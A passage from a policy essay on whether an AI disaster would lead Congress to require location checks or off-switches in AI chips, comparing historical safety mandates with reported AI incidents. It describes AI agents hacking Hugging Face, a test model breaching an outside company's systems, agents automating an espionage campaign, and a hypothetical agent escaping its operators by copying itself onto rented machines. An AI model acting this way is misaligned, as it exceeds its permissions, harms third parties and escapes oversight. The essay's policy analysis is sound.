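Regulators also rarely had to deal with manufacturers. Airlines, shipowners and railroads were already under federal supervision, so the government told them what equipment to install and left them to find suppliers. Only the laws that followed the Mirai botnet put the duty mainly on the companies that made the product, because nobody could inspect millions of private homes.

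Mandates came faster when the proposal was further along before the disaster. Congress took 16 or 17 months to pass the aircraft and tanker mandates, but only about a month to pass the train mandate, because both houses had already voted on it. The TSA took three weeks because it already had the power to act. The size of the disaster does not explain the order, since the Cerritos air collision killed more than three times as many people as the Chatsworth train collision, and nobody died in the Colonial Pipeline attack.

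### How AI chips compare

The first feature, the existence of a device, varies by type of chip control. Software location checks already run on cooperative customers' chips, so they are at least as far along as the aircraft system was in 1986. Tamper-resistant meters and off-switches are further from use than positive train control was in 2008, because some parts of that system already existed by then.

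The Chatsworth train collision shows that Congress may well require equipment that nobody has built if legislators believe it would have prevented the deaths, and then extend the deadline when companies miss it. This is a good reason to doubt what the grades from Barnett and colleagues suggested, that a government in a hurry would choose something other than chip mechanisms. Congress is therefore more likely to require off-switches in AI chips than the state of the technology suggests, but companies are no more likely to have them working by the first deadline.

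The second feature counts against chip mandates. AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, an independent body that spent decades telling Congress which device was missing and which accidents it would have prevented. The chip bills in Congress are mainly a response to smuggling. After an AI disaster, legislators would have no long official record of similar disasters that a mechanism in a chip would have prevented.

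Advocates of chip mandates might not need a finished investigation, however. The NTSB published its report on Chatsworth in January 2010, 15 months after the act became law. In October 2008, Congress had a simple account of the crash and many earlier recommendations. Advocates could try to build such a record now by asking investigators of smaller AI incidents whether any mechanism would have helped.

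Location checks do worst on prevention, because they could not stop an agent in an American data centre from disabling a hospital network. That case would look more like the Colonial Pipeline attack, in which a company had failed to use available protections, and the natural response would be a rule for the developer, the data centre or the hospital. If the attackers had used smuggled chips, the argument for location checks would be much more persuasive, and supporters of the Chip Security Act already know how to make it.

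Off-switches fit a loss-of-control incident better. The claim that the chip would have stopped the agent parallels the claim that the system would have stopped the train. But a developer that still controls its model could shut it down without new hardware, so legislators would need a reason to distrust that simpler solution before they required the chip.

Chips fit the fourth feature well, since a regulator could easily reach both their designers and the largest data centres. Congress could put the duty on the designers, as California did with connected devices, or require data-centre operators to buy only compliant chips, as it required railroads to install train control. The second approach has succeeded more often in these cases, and it would let a regulator start with the largest sites.

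Apple was still hard to regulate, even though it was easy to reach. A company that can change every device also has the money to fight a mandate and the technical authority to say that the change is dangerous. Nvidia has already argued that kill switches are dangerous, but it would find it harder to argue this about location checks, which it now requires of some customers.

A House committee has approved the Chip Security Act and the Senate's defence bill includes it, which puts it roughly where the rail bill was before Chatsworth. It could pass within weeks of an incident, or without one. No bill to put mechanisms in chips in American data centres has got nearly so far. Judging by Cerritos and the Exxon Valdez, such a law might take about a year and a half after an incident, and bills on AI models would compete with it for attention during that time.

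AI chips could get mandatory equipment much faster than trains or tankers did. Tankers last for decades, while the number of AI chips is growing so quickly that compliant ones could soon outnumber the rest. A chip designer can also add a mechanism to every new chip, while 41 railroads had to fit equipment to existing locomotives and track and make their systems work together.

But an installed mechanism would be less reliable in a chip than in a train. Railroads gain nothing by disabling their brakes, and the engineer at Chatsworth would have had no reason to object to a system that would have saved his life. A smuggler would try to defeat a chip's location check, and an AI agent that had escaped its operators' control might too. Railroad regulators could declare success once the equipment worked on the last mile of track, but a chip regulator would have to keep testing for tampering by owners.

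### How much six cases can show

The six cases can't show how often disasters lead to device mandates, because they were chosen for their interesting outcomes. A broader list from AI Impacts suggests that it doesn't happen often. The list describes twelve events or types of event, from nuclear accidents to unethical medical experiments, and the policies that followed. Equipment appears among the results for only one, the Exxon Valdez. The others were followed by treaties, moratoria, ethics boards or very little. The comparison is rough, because AI Impacts did not study every example closely and a device could not have solved some of the problems, such as experiments on patients who had not consented.

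Rail accidents also show the risk of selection bias. Chatsworth is famous because a law followed it, but dozens of other preventable rail accidents led only to another recommendation. Anyone who predicted a mandate after each of them would have been wrong for almost 40 years.

Foreign competition was also a smaller obstacle to these mandates than it would be to a chip mandate. American railroads had no foreign rivals on their own tracks, and foreign airlines and shipowners had to meet American requirements to use American airspace and ports. A developer in Beijing could compete with American AI companies without using American chips with off-switches, so opponents could argue that a domestic mandate would help China.

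The most important difference is that location checks and meters collect information about what owners do, while brakes and hulls protect people without monitoring anyone. The aftermath of the Chatsworth crash suggests that such monitoring equipment is harder to require. In its report on the crash, the NTSB recommended cameras and microphones in every locomotive cab, with managers regularly reviewing the recordings. It had asked for voice recorders since 1997, but the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had refused. Metrolink installed cameras voluntarily, but the FRA did not require them until October 2023, and then only on passenger trains.

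The same crash led to a law on automatic braking within 34 days and to a narrower rule on cameras after 15 years. The comparison isn't perfect, because automatic braking would have prevented the collision directly, while cameras would only have discouraged the engineer from texting. Most chip mechanisms now under discussion are more like the cameras in this respect.

Congress has sometimes put safety ahead of privacy. In a statement attached to the Chatsworth report, NTSB chairman Deborah Hersman noted that the board had recommended drug and alcohol testing for rail workers since the early 1980s. After two major accidents later that decade, Congress decided that the benefits outweighed the loss of privacy. The workers tested were operating trains full of passengers, and most of the public would never have to take the test. Supporters of a chip mandate confined to the largest data centres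 could make a similar argument.

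## How the kind of harm and the evidence of its cause would steer the response

After an AI disaster, legislators might wait years for as clear an account of the cause as Congress had within weeks of the Chatsworth crash. To attribute the harm, investigators would need to establish which AI system contributed to it, who was using the system, and where and on what chips it ran. They can establish one of these without the others, and each finding supports a different kind of law.

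| Finding | Who probably holds the evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The developer, if it runs the model on its own servers | A model rule, such as testing, incident reporting or a shutdown capability |
| The user | The developer, a cloud company or an intelligence agency | Prosecution, sanctions or identity checks on customers |
| The place and chips | A cloud company, a data centre or a chip seller | A rule for data centres, or a chip mandate |

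If investigators trace the attack on the hospital network to a particular company's model, senators can ask why the company's tests missed the danger and why it didn't shut the model down sooner. Both questions lead to rules for models. If investigators identify criminals who instructed the agent, prosecutors have a case. Either way, the chips matter only if their location or ownership helps explain the harm.

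Even evidence about hardware doesn't always favour a chip mandate. If the agent ran in a well-known data centre in Virginia, the operator could have cut it off, and legislators could require data centres to respond faster. A chip mandate becomes more attractive if smugglers supplied the chips, or if officials spent days unable to find them.

### Why AI's part in a biological attack would be hard to prove

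After a biological attack, investigators would have a pathogen to study long before they had any sign that AI was involved. To blame a model, they would have to show what the attackers could not have done without it. A record of the attackers' conversations with a chatbot would prove that they asked for help, but the attackers might have learned the same things from textbooks, videos or a colleague.

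*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much AI helps. In a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off.

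Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five harmless tasks that stood in for producing a virus. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in laboratory methods. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The main measure was completion of all three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

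The other results slightly favored AI. People who had it did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. They also generally got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even hindered people slightly.

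That estimate allows a rough calculation of how often AI would be the deciding factor. Suppose AI makes people *R* times as likely to succeed at a task, and never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. For every *R* successes with AI, one would have happened anyway, so the share of successes that depended on AI is

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*.

The share is about 30% at the central estimate of *R*, 1.42, and about 62% at the top of the range, 2.62. Civil courts usually ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm, which would require an *R* above 2. At the central estimate, a novice who completed one of these tasks with a mid-2025 model would probably have managed it without one.

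The trial doesn't show that AI is harmless. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial also didn't test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

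Newer models may help more. The research groups SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A better model could avoid such errors more easily than it could give a novice hands-on skill. If untrained people then did something that had previously required experts, AI's contribution would be easier to prove.

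Proof of that contribution would still provide little information about chips. The developer's records may not even show where the user was. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while seeking help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Location verification would not have exposed them, because it checks where chips are rather than where customers are.

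### What Congress did before anyone solved the anthrax case

Congress sometimes acts before investigators know who caused the harm. In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. The letters killed five people and sickened 17 others. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) says that in the early years investigators did not know whether a state, a terrorist group or an individual was responsible. They examined more than 1,000 possible suspects and conducted more than 10,000 interviews. One scientist came under public suspicion in 2002, but genetic analysis later cleared him.

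In 2007, investigators traced the spores to a single batch at a US Army research institute. They concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist who maintained it, had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested that conclusion. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the scientific methods, and the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents* include the government's February 2011 reply.

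By the time investigators traced the spores, the main new laws had been in force for years.

| Date | The investigation | The law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2001 | Officials announce the first anthrax case | An existing rule covers transfers of dangerous pathogens between laboratories |
| 26 October 2001 | Sender unknown | The USA PATRIOT Act restricts who may have access to these pathogens |
| 12 June 2002 | Sender unknown | A bioterrorism act requires laboratories that possess them to register |
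| 7 February 2003 | Sender unknown | Detailed regulations take effect |
| 2007 | Investigators identify the source batch | No change |
| 19 February 2010 | The government formally closes the case | No change |

The PATRIOT Act came 22 days after the first case was announced, but the letters were only part of the reason for it. The University of Louisville's *Select Agents and Toxin*, a guide for researchers, describes the act as a consequence of the 11 September attacks. The 2002 act is a clearer response to the letters. Previously, according to the CDC, the federal public-health agency, only laboratories that wanted to transfer the listed pathogens had to register. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* traces that requirement to a 1996 law, so Congress was extending an existing system.

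Congress did not know who had sent the 2001 letters, but it knew that they contained anthrax and that laboratories handled such material. After an AI-assisted biological attack, legislators would probably also begin by regulating pathogens, laboratories and their suppliers. They could pass those rules while experts were still arguing about whether AI had made a difference.

That argument could last a long time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) lists the anthrax letters, Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak and COVID-19 as cases whose origins investigators struggled to establish. A legislator who wanted a chip mandate would have to show where the pathogen came from, then what AI had contributed and why the chips were to blame.

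### Screening DNA orders

The strongest rival to a chip mandate after a biological attack is DNA synthesis screening. Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from specialist companies or make it themselves on benchtop machines. Screening requires the supplier to check whether the requested sequence is linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This could stop an attacker whether the plan came from a chatbot or a textbook, so legislators can support it without knowing what AI contributed.

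On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA synthesizers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

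The policy includes a requirement very similar to the licence to run that some researchers want for AI chips. A new benchtop DNA synthesizer must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. So the federal government has already decided to require a hardware lock to reduce biological risk, but on DNA synthesizers rather than AI chips.

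It also faces the problem of equipment already in use. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) cites a warning, reported in the journal Science, from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the policy covers new machines but not the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines.

The larger gap is that the policy exempts privately funded buyers, and a later president could change the policy. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close that gap. Senator Tom Cotton, who also introduced the Chip Security Act, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

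Unlike chip mandates, mandatory DNA synthesis screening has support from the companies it would regulate. Gammack, the head of one DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that "companies do not usually ask the government to regulate them", but that his industry does. Responsible suppliers bear the cost of screening and may lose orders to competitors that skip it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's momentum to this industry support, biosecurity incidents, and agreement between the parties on national security.

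AI companies also support mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter in June 2026 calling for a screening law. They may well be worried about biological attacks, but the law would also put most of the work on synthesis companies rather than their own.

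Some legislators already connect AI with tighter rules on DNA synthesis. In a letter about AI to the White House science office, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked whether the administration was considering such rules. After an attack, their supporters would have bills already drafted, a federal standard in preparation and few organized opponents. The rail bill was in a similar position before the Chatsworth collision.

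But screening could fail. Gammack warns that most current systems compare orders with known threats, and that AI may produce dangerous sequences that do not resemble them. If an attacker got past screening this way, investigators would have much better evidence that the attack had depended on AI, and legislators would have a reason to restrict the models used.

They would have less reason to turn to chips. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* recommends investment in disease surveillance, medical countermeasures, forensics, model evaluation and safeguards, and better screening, but its list does not include chip mechanisms. The administration's July 2026 policy on high-risk biology research likewise places its duties on researchers, institutions and funders, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls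 for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### When the developer's logs identify the attacker

Investigators of a cyberattack may be able to identify the AI system much faster, because a company that runs a closed model keeps records of how customers use it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. The company detected suspicious use of its Claude model in mid-September 2025 and published its findings about two months later, on 13 November.

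Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude automated 80% to 90% of the operation.

Anthropic could therefore identify the system and, with less certainty, the user. Nobody needed to search for the chips, because Claude ran on servers that Anthropic or its hosts controlled. Anthropic could stop the activity through its own service.

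No government appears to have adopted a chip mandate or a model rule in direct response to the campaign. Espionage is common, nobody is known to have died, and Anthropic had disrupted the campaign before the public heard of it, so there was little pressure to act quickly. The Chip Security Act had been before Congress for six months, and Chinese state hackers were the kind of adversary its supporters worried about. But a tracker on exported chips would not have hindered hackers who were using an American company's service over the internet.

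The user's identity could still help a chip bill. If the same group had shut down hospitals, members of Congress might have demanded tougher export controls simply because the attackers worked for China. David Feith argued similarly when he cited Mythos in support of the chip bills. A location-verification law could pass on that argument, even though the evidence about the attack would not support it.

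Evidence that the attackers had used smuggled chips would support a chip mandate, but could be hard to get. If the attackers had run their own copy of a model in a Chinese data centre full of smuggled Nvidia processors, the victims' records would usually show only the last computer the attackers passed through. Investigators might need a defector, a seized server or an intelligence source inside the data centre.

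When attribution depends on a developer's logs, the public also depends on the developer's honesty. Anthropic chose what to publish, and outsiders could not check most of its evidence. A legislator worried about this could propose model rules that require developers to keep certain records, report misuse and open their logs to investigators. Congress could also settle who pays for the damage. The White House's AI task force made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks in November 2026, according to a headline summary by Newsroom America.

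### How long it took to trace the Hugging Face breach

In the July 2026 breach, the agents' developer took several days to recognize them. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which dates the campaign from 9 to 13 July and includes about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from its own records and from logs the agents had left on another service.

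According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face when it disclosed the attack on 16 July to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI was investigating a security problem in its own systems and cancelling stolen credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

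OpenAI thus traced the breach 11 days after the campaign began, seven days after it ended and four days after the public disclosure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives a slightly different figure, which fits the period from 11 July, when the weekend attack on Hugging Face itself began, to OpenAI's public admission on 21 July.

By comparison, tracing the anthrax spores took roughly six years. Investigators started with many possible suspects and had to develop new genetic tests to narrow them down. OpenAI already had records of what its agents had done. It only had to match one entry with something the victim had seen, and a list of stolen credentials was enough.

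Logs are useful only if someone understands them in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about suspicious agent activity on 27 June, but staff decided that the test did not need to stop. The company connected its agents with the breach 23 days after the alert. A rule requiring developers to investigate or report such alerts would address this failure directly.

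Outside investigators later saw only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the June alert. California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission can demand a wider range of documents, but only because they know which company to ask.

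Once OpenAI had recognized the agents, it named the two models involved, according to CyberScoop: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that drove most of the attack. The remedies in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concern network security, confinement, monitoring, training and incident response. The evidence pointed to mistakes in how OpenAI had tested its models, which it could correct without changing its chips.

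Rules for AI models can slow attribution as well as support it. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face first asked two Anthropic models to analyse the attack logs, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. If legislators responded to an attack by requiring stricter filters, they would need an exception for people investigating later attacks.

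### An agent on hardware nobody can identify

For four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, nobody knew whose agents had attacked it or where they had been running. That uncertainty could have lasted for months if someone had installed a downloaded model on private servers, or if an agent had copied itself to machines rented under false names. No developer would have logs to match with the victim's, and ordering a developer to shut down its model would not stop that copy.

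Investigators would have to trace the agent back from the hospital network one computer at a time, asking each owner for records. The next computer might be in another country, and any company along the route might have deleted its logs or might refuse to help. Officials giving daily briefings about an agent they could not find would have a strong reason to ask why powerful chips didn't report their location.

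Chip mechanisms would be of limited help in tracing an attack. Investigators could use a register of chip locations to find out who owned the processors in a particular building, but they would first have to trace the attack to that building. If nearly every chip reported its location, investigators could focus on the chips that did not, but only after compliant chips had replaced most of the older ones. Meters might also fail to single out the agent.

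An off-switch would have a good chance of stopping the agent only if officials disabled a large number of chips, including some that hospitals and power companies needed. Officials might reasonably decide that this would do more harm than the attack. Stricter identity checks by cloud companies would be cheaper and quicker to introduce, and would help find agents on rented machines, though not on private ones.

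Legislators might still vote for a chip mandate, because the missing information would be about chips. They could act before investigators had finished, as Congress did in 2001. But Congress knew then that the laboratories it was regulating held dangerous pathogens, whereas here it would have to assume that trackers would have led investigators to the agent. Opponents could answer that the agent might have been running on an old chip, or on a smuggled one whose owner had disabled the tracker.

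Even so, the incident most likely to produce chip mandates is probably an agent still causing harm on hardware that nobody can find. This is an inference, since no serious incident of that kind is on record. Switching off chips would not stop a pathogen from spreading, and when people direct a cyberattack, the government can pursue them. With an escaped agent, the urgent task would be finding the hardware, and the public would understand why without a technical explanation.

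A cyberattack traced to smuggled chips could produce a narrower law more quickly, because the Chip Security Act is already drafted for that problem. A biological attack would be the least likely to lead to a chip mandate, since AI's role would be hard to prove and Congress could turn to the screening bills that are ready instead. Supporters of a wider mandate would also have to hope that the search for the incident's source lasted long enough for Congress to act. In July 2026, OpenAI identified its own agents as the source the day before the first of the new AI bills was introduced.

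## Open-weight or closed, domestic or foreign

Once investigators have identified the model behind an attack, officials need someone to give orders to. The developer of a closed American model can switch it off the same day. But a developer can't stop copies that people have downloaded, and if the developer is Chinese, American officials may have no way to compel it to act.

An incident may also involve a model developer, a user and chips that are each in a different country, and a rule usually applies to only one of the three. Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Ashburn, Virginia, as Feith told senators in June 2026. By contrast, Airbnb's customer-service agent uses Qwen, a model made by Alibaba of China, but the company says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration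 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic applied to users. It covered foreign nationals both in the United States and abroad, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). A location check applies to chips, and a ban on Chinese models would apply to particular developers' models.

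Suppose a criminal in Brazil rents chips in Virginia and uses a downloaded Chinese model to disable a hospital network. A location check would find nothing wrong because the chips are where they should be. A ban on Chinese models would help only if the cloud company could tell which model its customer had loaded. An identity check on foreign cloud customers would fit this case better than either measure.

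### Why open weights cut both ways

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, choose its customers and withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights permanently loses these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute. Users can also remove the model's built-in safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that current governance frameworks are not equipped for these risks.

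The best argument for controlling hardware is that if nobody can recall a model, the chips running its copies may be the only part of the system that a government can still reach.

The argument applies mainly to misuse. Whoever runs a copy can still turn it off, so if an honest company loses control of an agent built on a downloaded model, officials can order the company to shut down its servers. An attacker will ignore such an order. Once an agent has moved to other people's machines, its original operator can't control it, whether or not the developer published the weights.

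The trouble with relying on hardware is how little of it a copy needs. A model runs quickly only if its weights fit in the chips' memory, so developers often shrink the weights by storing each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. For a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the weights then take up

1.05 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 525 billion bytes, or about 525 GB.

A server with eight chips of 141 GB each has

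8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB.

One server can therefore hold the whole model, with about 600 GB left for the text it is working on.

The largest open-weight models need somewhat more. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1,400 GB, which is too much for one such server but fits on two.

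A rule for large clusters would not cover either. A cluster would have needed tens of thousands of chips to fall under Executive Order 14110, compared with eight or sixteen here.

A mandate covering every new chip, regardless of cluster size, would apply to these servers if their chips were new enough. But officials would still have to find out which server was running the dangerous model.

Some copies don't need data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match the performance of frontier AI within a year. The Chip Security Act covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, so it would not apply to an ordinary gaming computer.

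Hardware controls are more likely to work against large operations than small ones. A group running thousands of agents day and night would need many servers, and its electricity use or cloud bills might attract attention. But a few people planning a biological attack could get all their answers from one server.

### How far open-weight models trail

The most capable models are still closed, so the first disaster of a new kind would probably involve a closed model. How soon an open-weight model could do the same depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

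Researchers measure the lag in different ways. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's general index of model capability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch AI's cyber index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* (Mondaq) reports an estimate from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body.

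| Date | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General capability | 4 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI, in Mondaq | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Mid-2026 | AISI | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Cyber capability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro; 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |

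The smaller figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of the four-month estimate, the true gap would be close to CAISI's eight months.

AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen in most of 2025, but it may be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American developers were making distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) harder. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, reportedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced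 chips. If that report is right, hardware controls can slow the arrival of dangerous open models, though they do little about models already downloaded.

A lagging model can still be dangerous. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open-weight model. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies more to poorly protected organizations than to well-protected ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

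The lag may also be shorter than the time it takes to legislate. If a closed model caused a disaster and a shutdown rule took about a year to come into force, as California's SB 53 did, open-weight models might have comparable abilities by then. The rule would still help with newer closed models, but attackers could download an open-weight one instead. Chip mechanisms that engineers have yet to develop would take even longer. AISI treats the lag mainly as time for defenders to prepare, which is a more realistic use of a few months.

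### Four possible culprits

The table shows what the US government could probably do if each kind of model caused a disaster. The entries are inferences from existing powers, bills and companies' behaviour, because no government has yet had to make this choice.

| Model | Who could be ordered to act | What a chip mandate could reach | Closest law or bill | Who would probably resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
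| American, closed | Developer and its cloud hosts | The developer's chips, if the mandate covered American data centres | Export controls; AI Kill Switch Act | Developer; customers who rely on the model |
| American, open-weight | Developer before release; websites and cloud companies afterwards | Compliant chips running copies, but not what they run | FRONTIER Act, before release | Chip makers, open-model developers and start-ups |
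| Foreign, closed | American companies that rent chips to the developer; the developer itself if it has American business | American chips that the developer bought or smuggled | Sanctions; Remote Access Security Act; Chip Security Act | The developer's government; chip sellers |
| Foreign, open-weight | American websites, cloud companies and users | Exported American chips; chips at home only under a wider mandate | Sanctions; a possible order on hosts | American users of the model; chip makers; Beijing |

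The June order to Anthropic is the best evidence of how the government would respond to an incident involving an American closed model. Mondaq describes how little procedure the order took. Commerce sent an unpublished letter on 12 June and a second letter on 26 June that exempted some trusted partners. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with extra safeguards. The government published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register, where its rules appear.

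A chip mandate would add little in this case unless the developer refused to obey or had lost control of its servers. Much of the resistance would come from customers. Ofonagoro notes in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* that a government shutdown could interrupt the work of businesses without a backup model. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that such shutdowns would damage American AI companies and the economies that depended on them.

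American open-weight models include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Washington has treated such models more leniently than closed ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that a January 2025 export rule covered certain closed weights but excluded published ones. According to Feith, the Trump administration stopped enforcing the wider rule in May 2025. The administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models too (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

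MacCarthy shows how odd this exemption could look after an accident. During testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems and altered them. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why it should then face less rigorous testing. If a published American model caused a disaster, legislators would probably end the exemption before they considered chip mandates. They could start from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which counts risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model among its catastrophic risks, so audits could begin before publication.

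Kimi K3 was briefly a foreign closed model. Moonshot introduced it on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, so the company could have withdrawn it for up to eleven days. The Chinese government could have ordered a withdrawal, but the US government could only have asked for one, imposed sanctions or cut off Moonshot's access to American suppliers. If such a model ran on rented chips in Virginia, an American cloud company could stop it immediately. If it ran on smuggled chips in China, the Chip Security Act might make it possible to detect that the chips were not at their approved location, but it would not let anyone disable them.

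Foreign open-weight models are the hardest for the government to deal with. Neither Washington nor Beijing can recall them, and many copies are already inside American companies. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to Hindustan Times. The most useful government orders would go to American companies that host the models, and those companies' customers would have good commercial reasons to object.

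This case also gives a chip bill its best political chance. Supporters could combine a frightening attack, a Chinese model and possibly smuggled chips in one argument, much as Feith used Mythos to argue for export controls. But they could win votes this way for a law that would not have helped, for instance if the copy of the model that disabled the hospitals had run in Virginia.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act treats released weights

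The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the shutdown bill that followed the Hugging Face breach, would do little about downloaded copies of models. Its text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so the sponsors had drafted it before the public knew of the incident that made it newsworthy.

A covered company must pass the bill's revenue test, operate the model or a system that includes it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. A developer that only published weights would not offer such a service and would probably also fail the revenue test.

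The bill could cover a developer that both published a model's weights and sold access to it, but the developer would have to stop only its own service. The developer would also have to preserve the weights and records and notify users as far as practicable. The bill does not require anyone to delete or disable copies held by others.

A cloud company that hosted someone else's open-weight model might also meet the conditions, if that one model earned it $500 million a year. The bill does not require the company to have trained the model, or the developer to be American. Homeland Security could therefore order a large American host to stop running a Chinese model, though smaller hosts would not be covered.

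Homeland Security could change this when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems each year. It would have to consider how developers make their weights available, but the bill does not specify whether publishing them should make coverage more or less likely. An official could treat publication as a reason for stricter rules, because nobody can withdraw the model later, or for an exemption, because the developer can no longer shut it down.

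The bill's sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, seems to have been thinking mainly of closed models. In an August account of an interview, Lieu's office (2026) reported him saying that Congress had to act that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. A disaster involving a downloaded model would expose the gap in his bill and might lead legislators to seek other remedies.

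### Licences, hosts and bans

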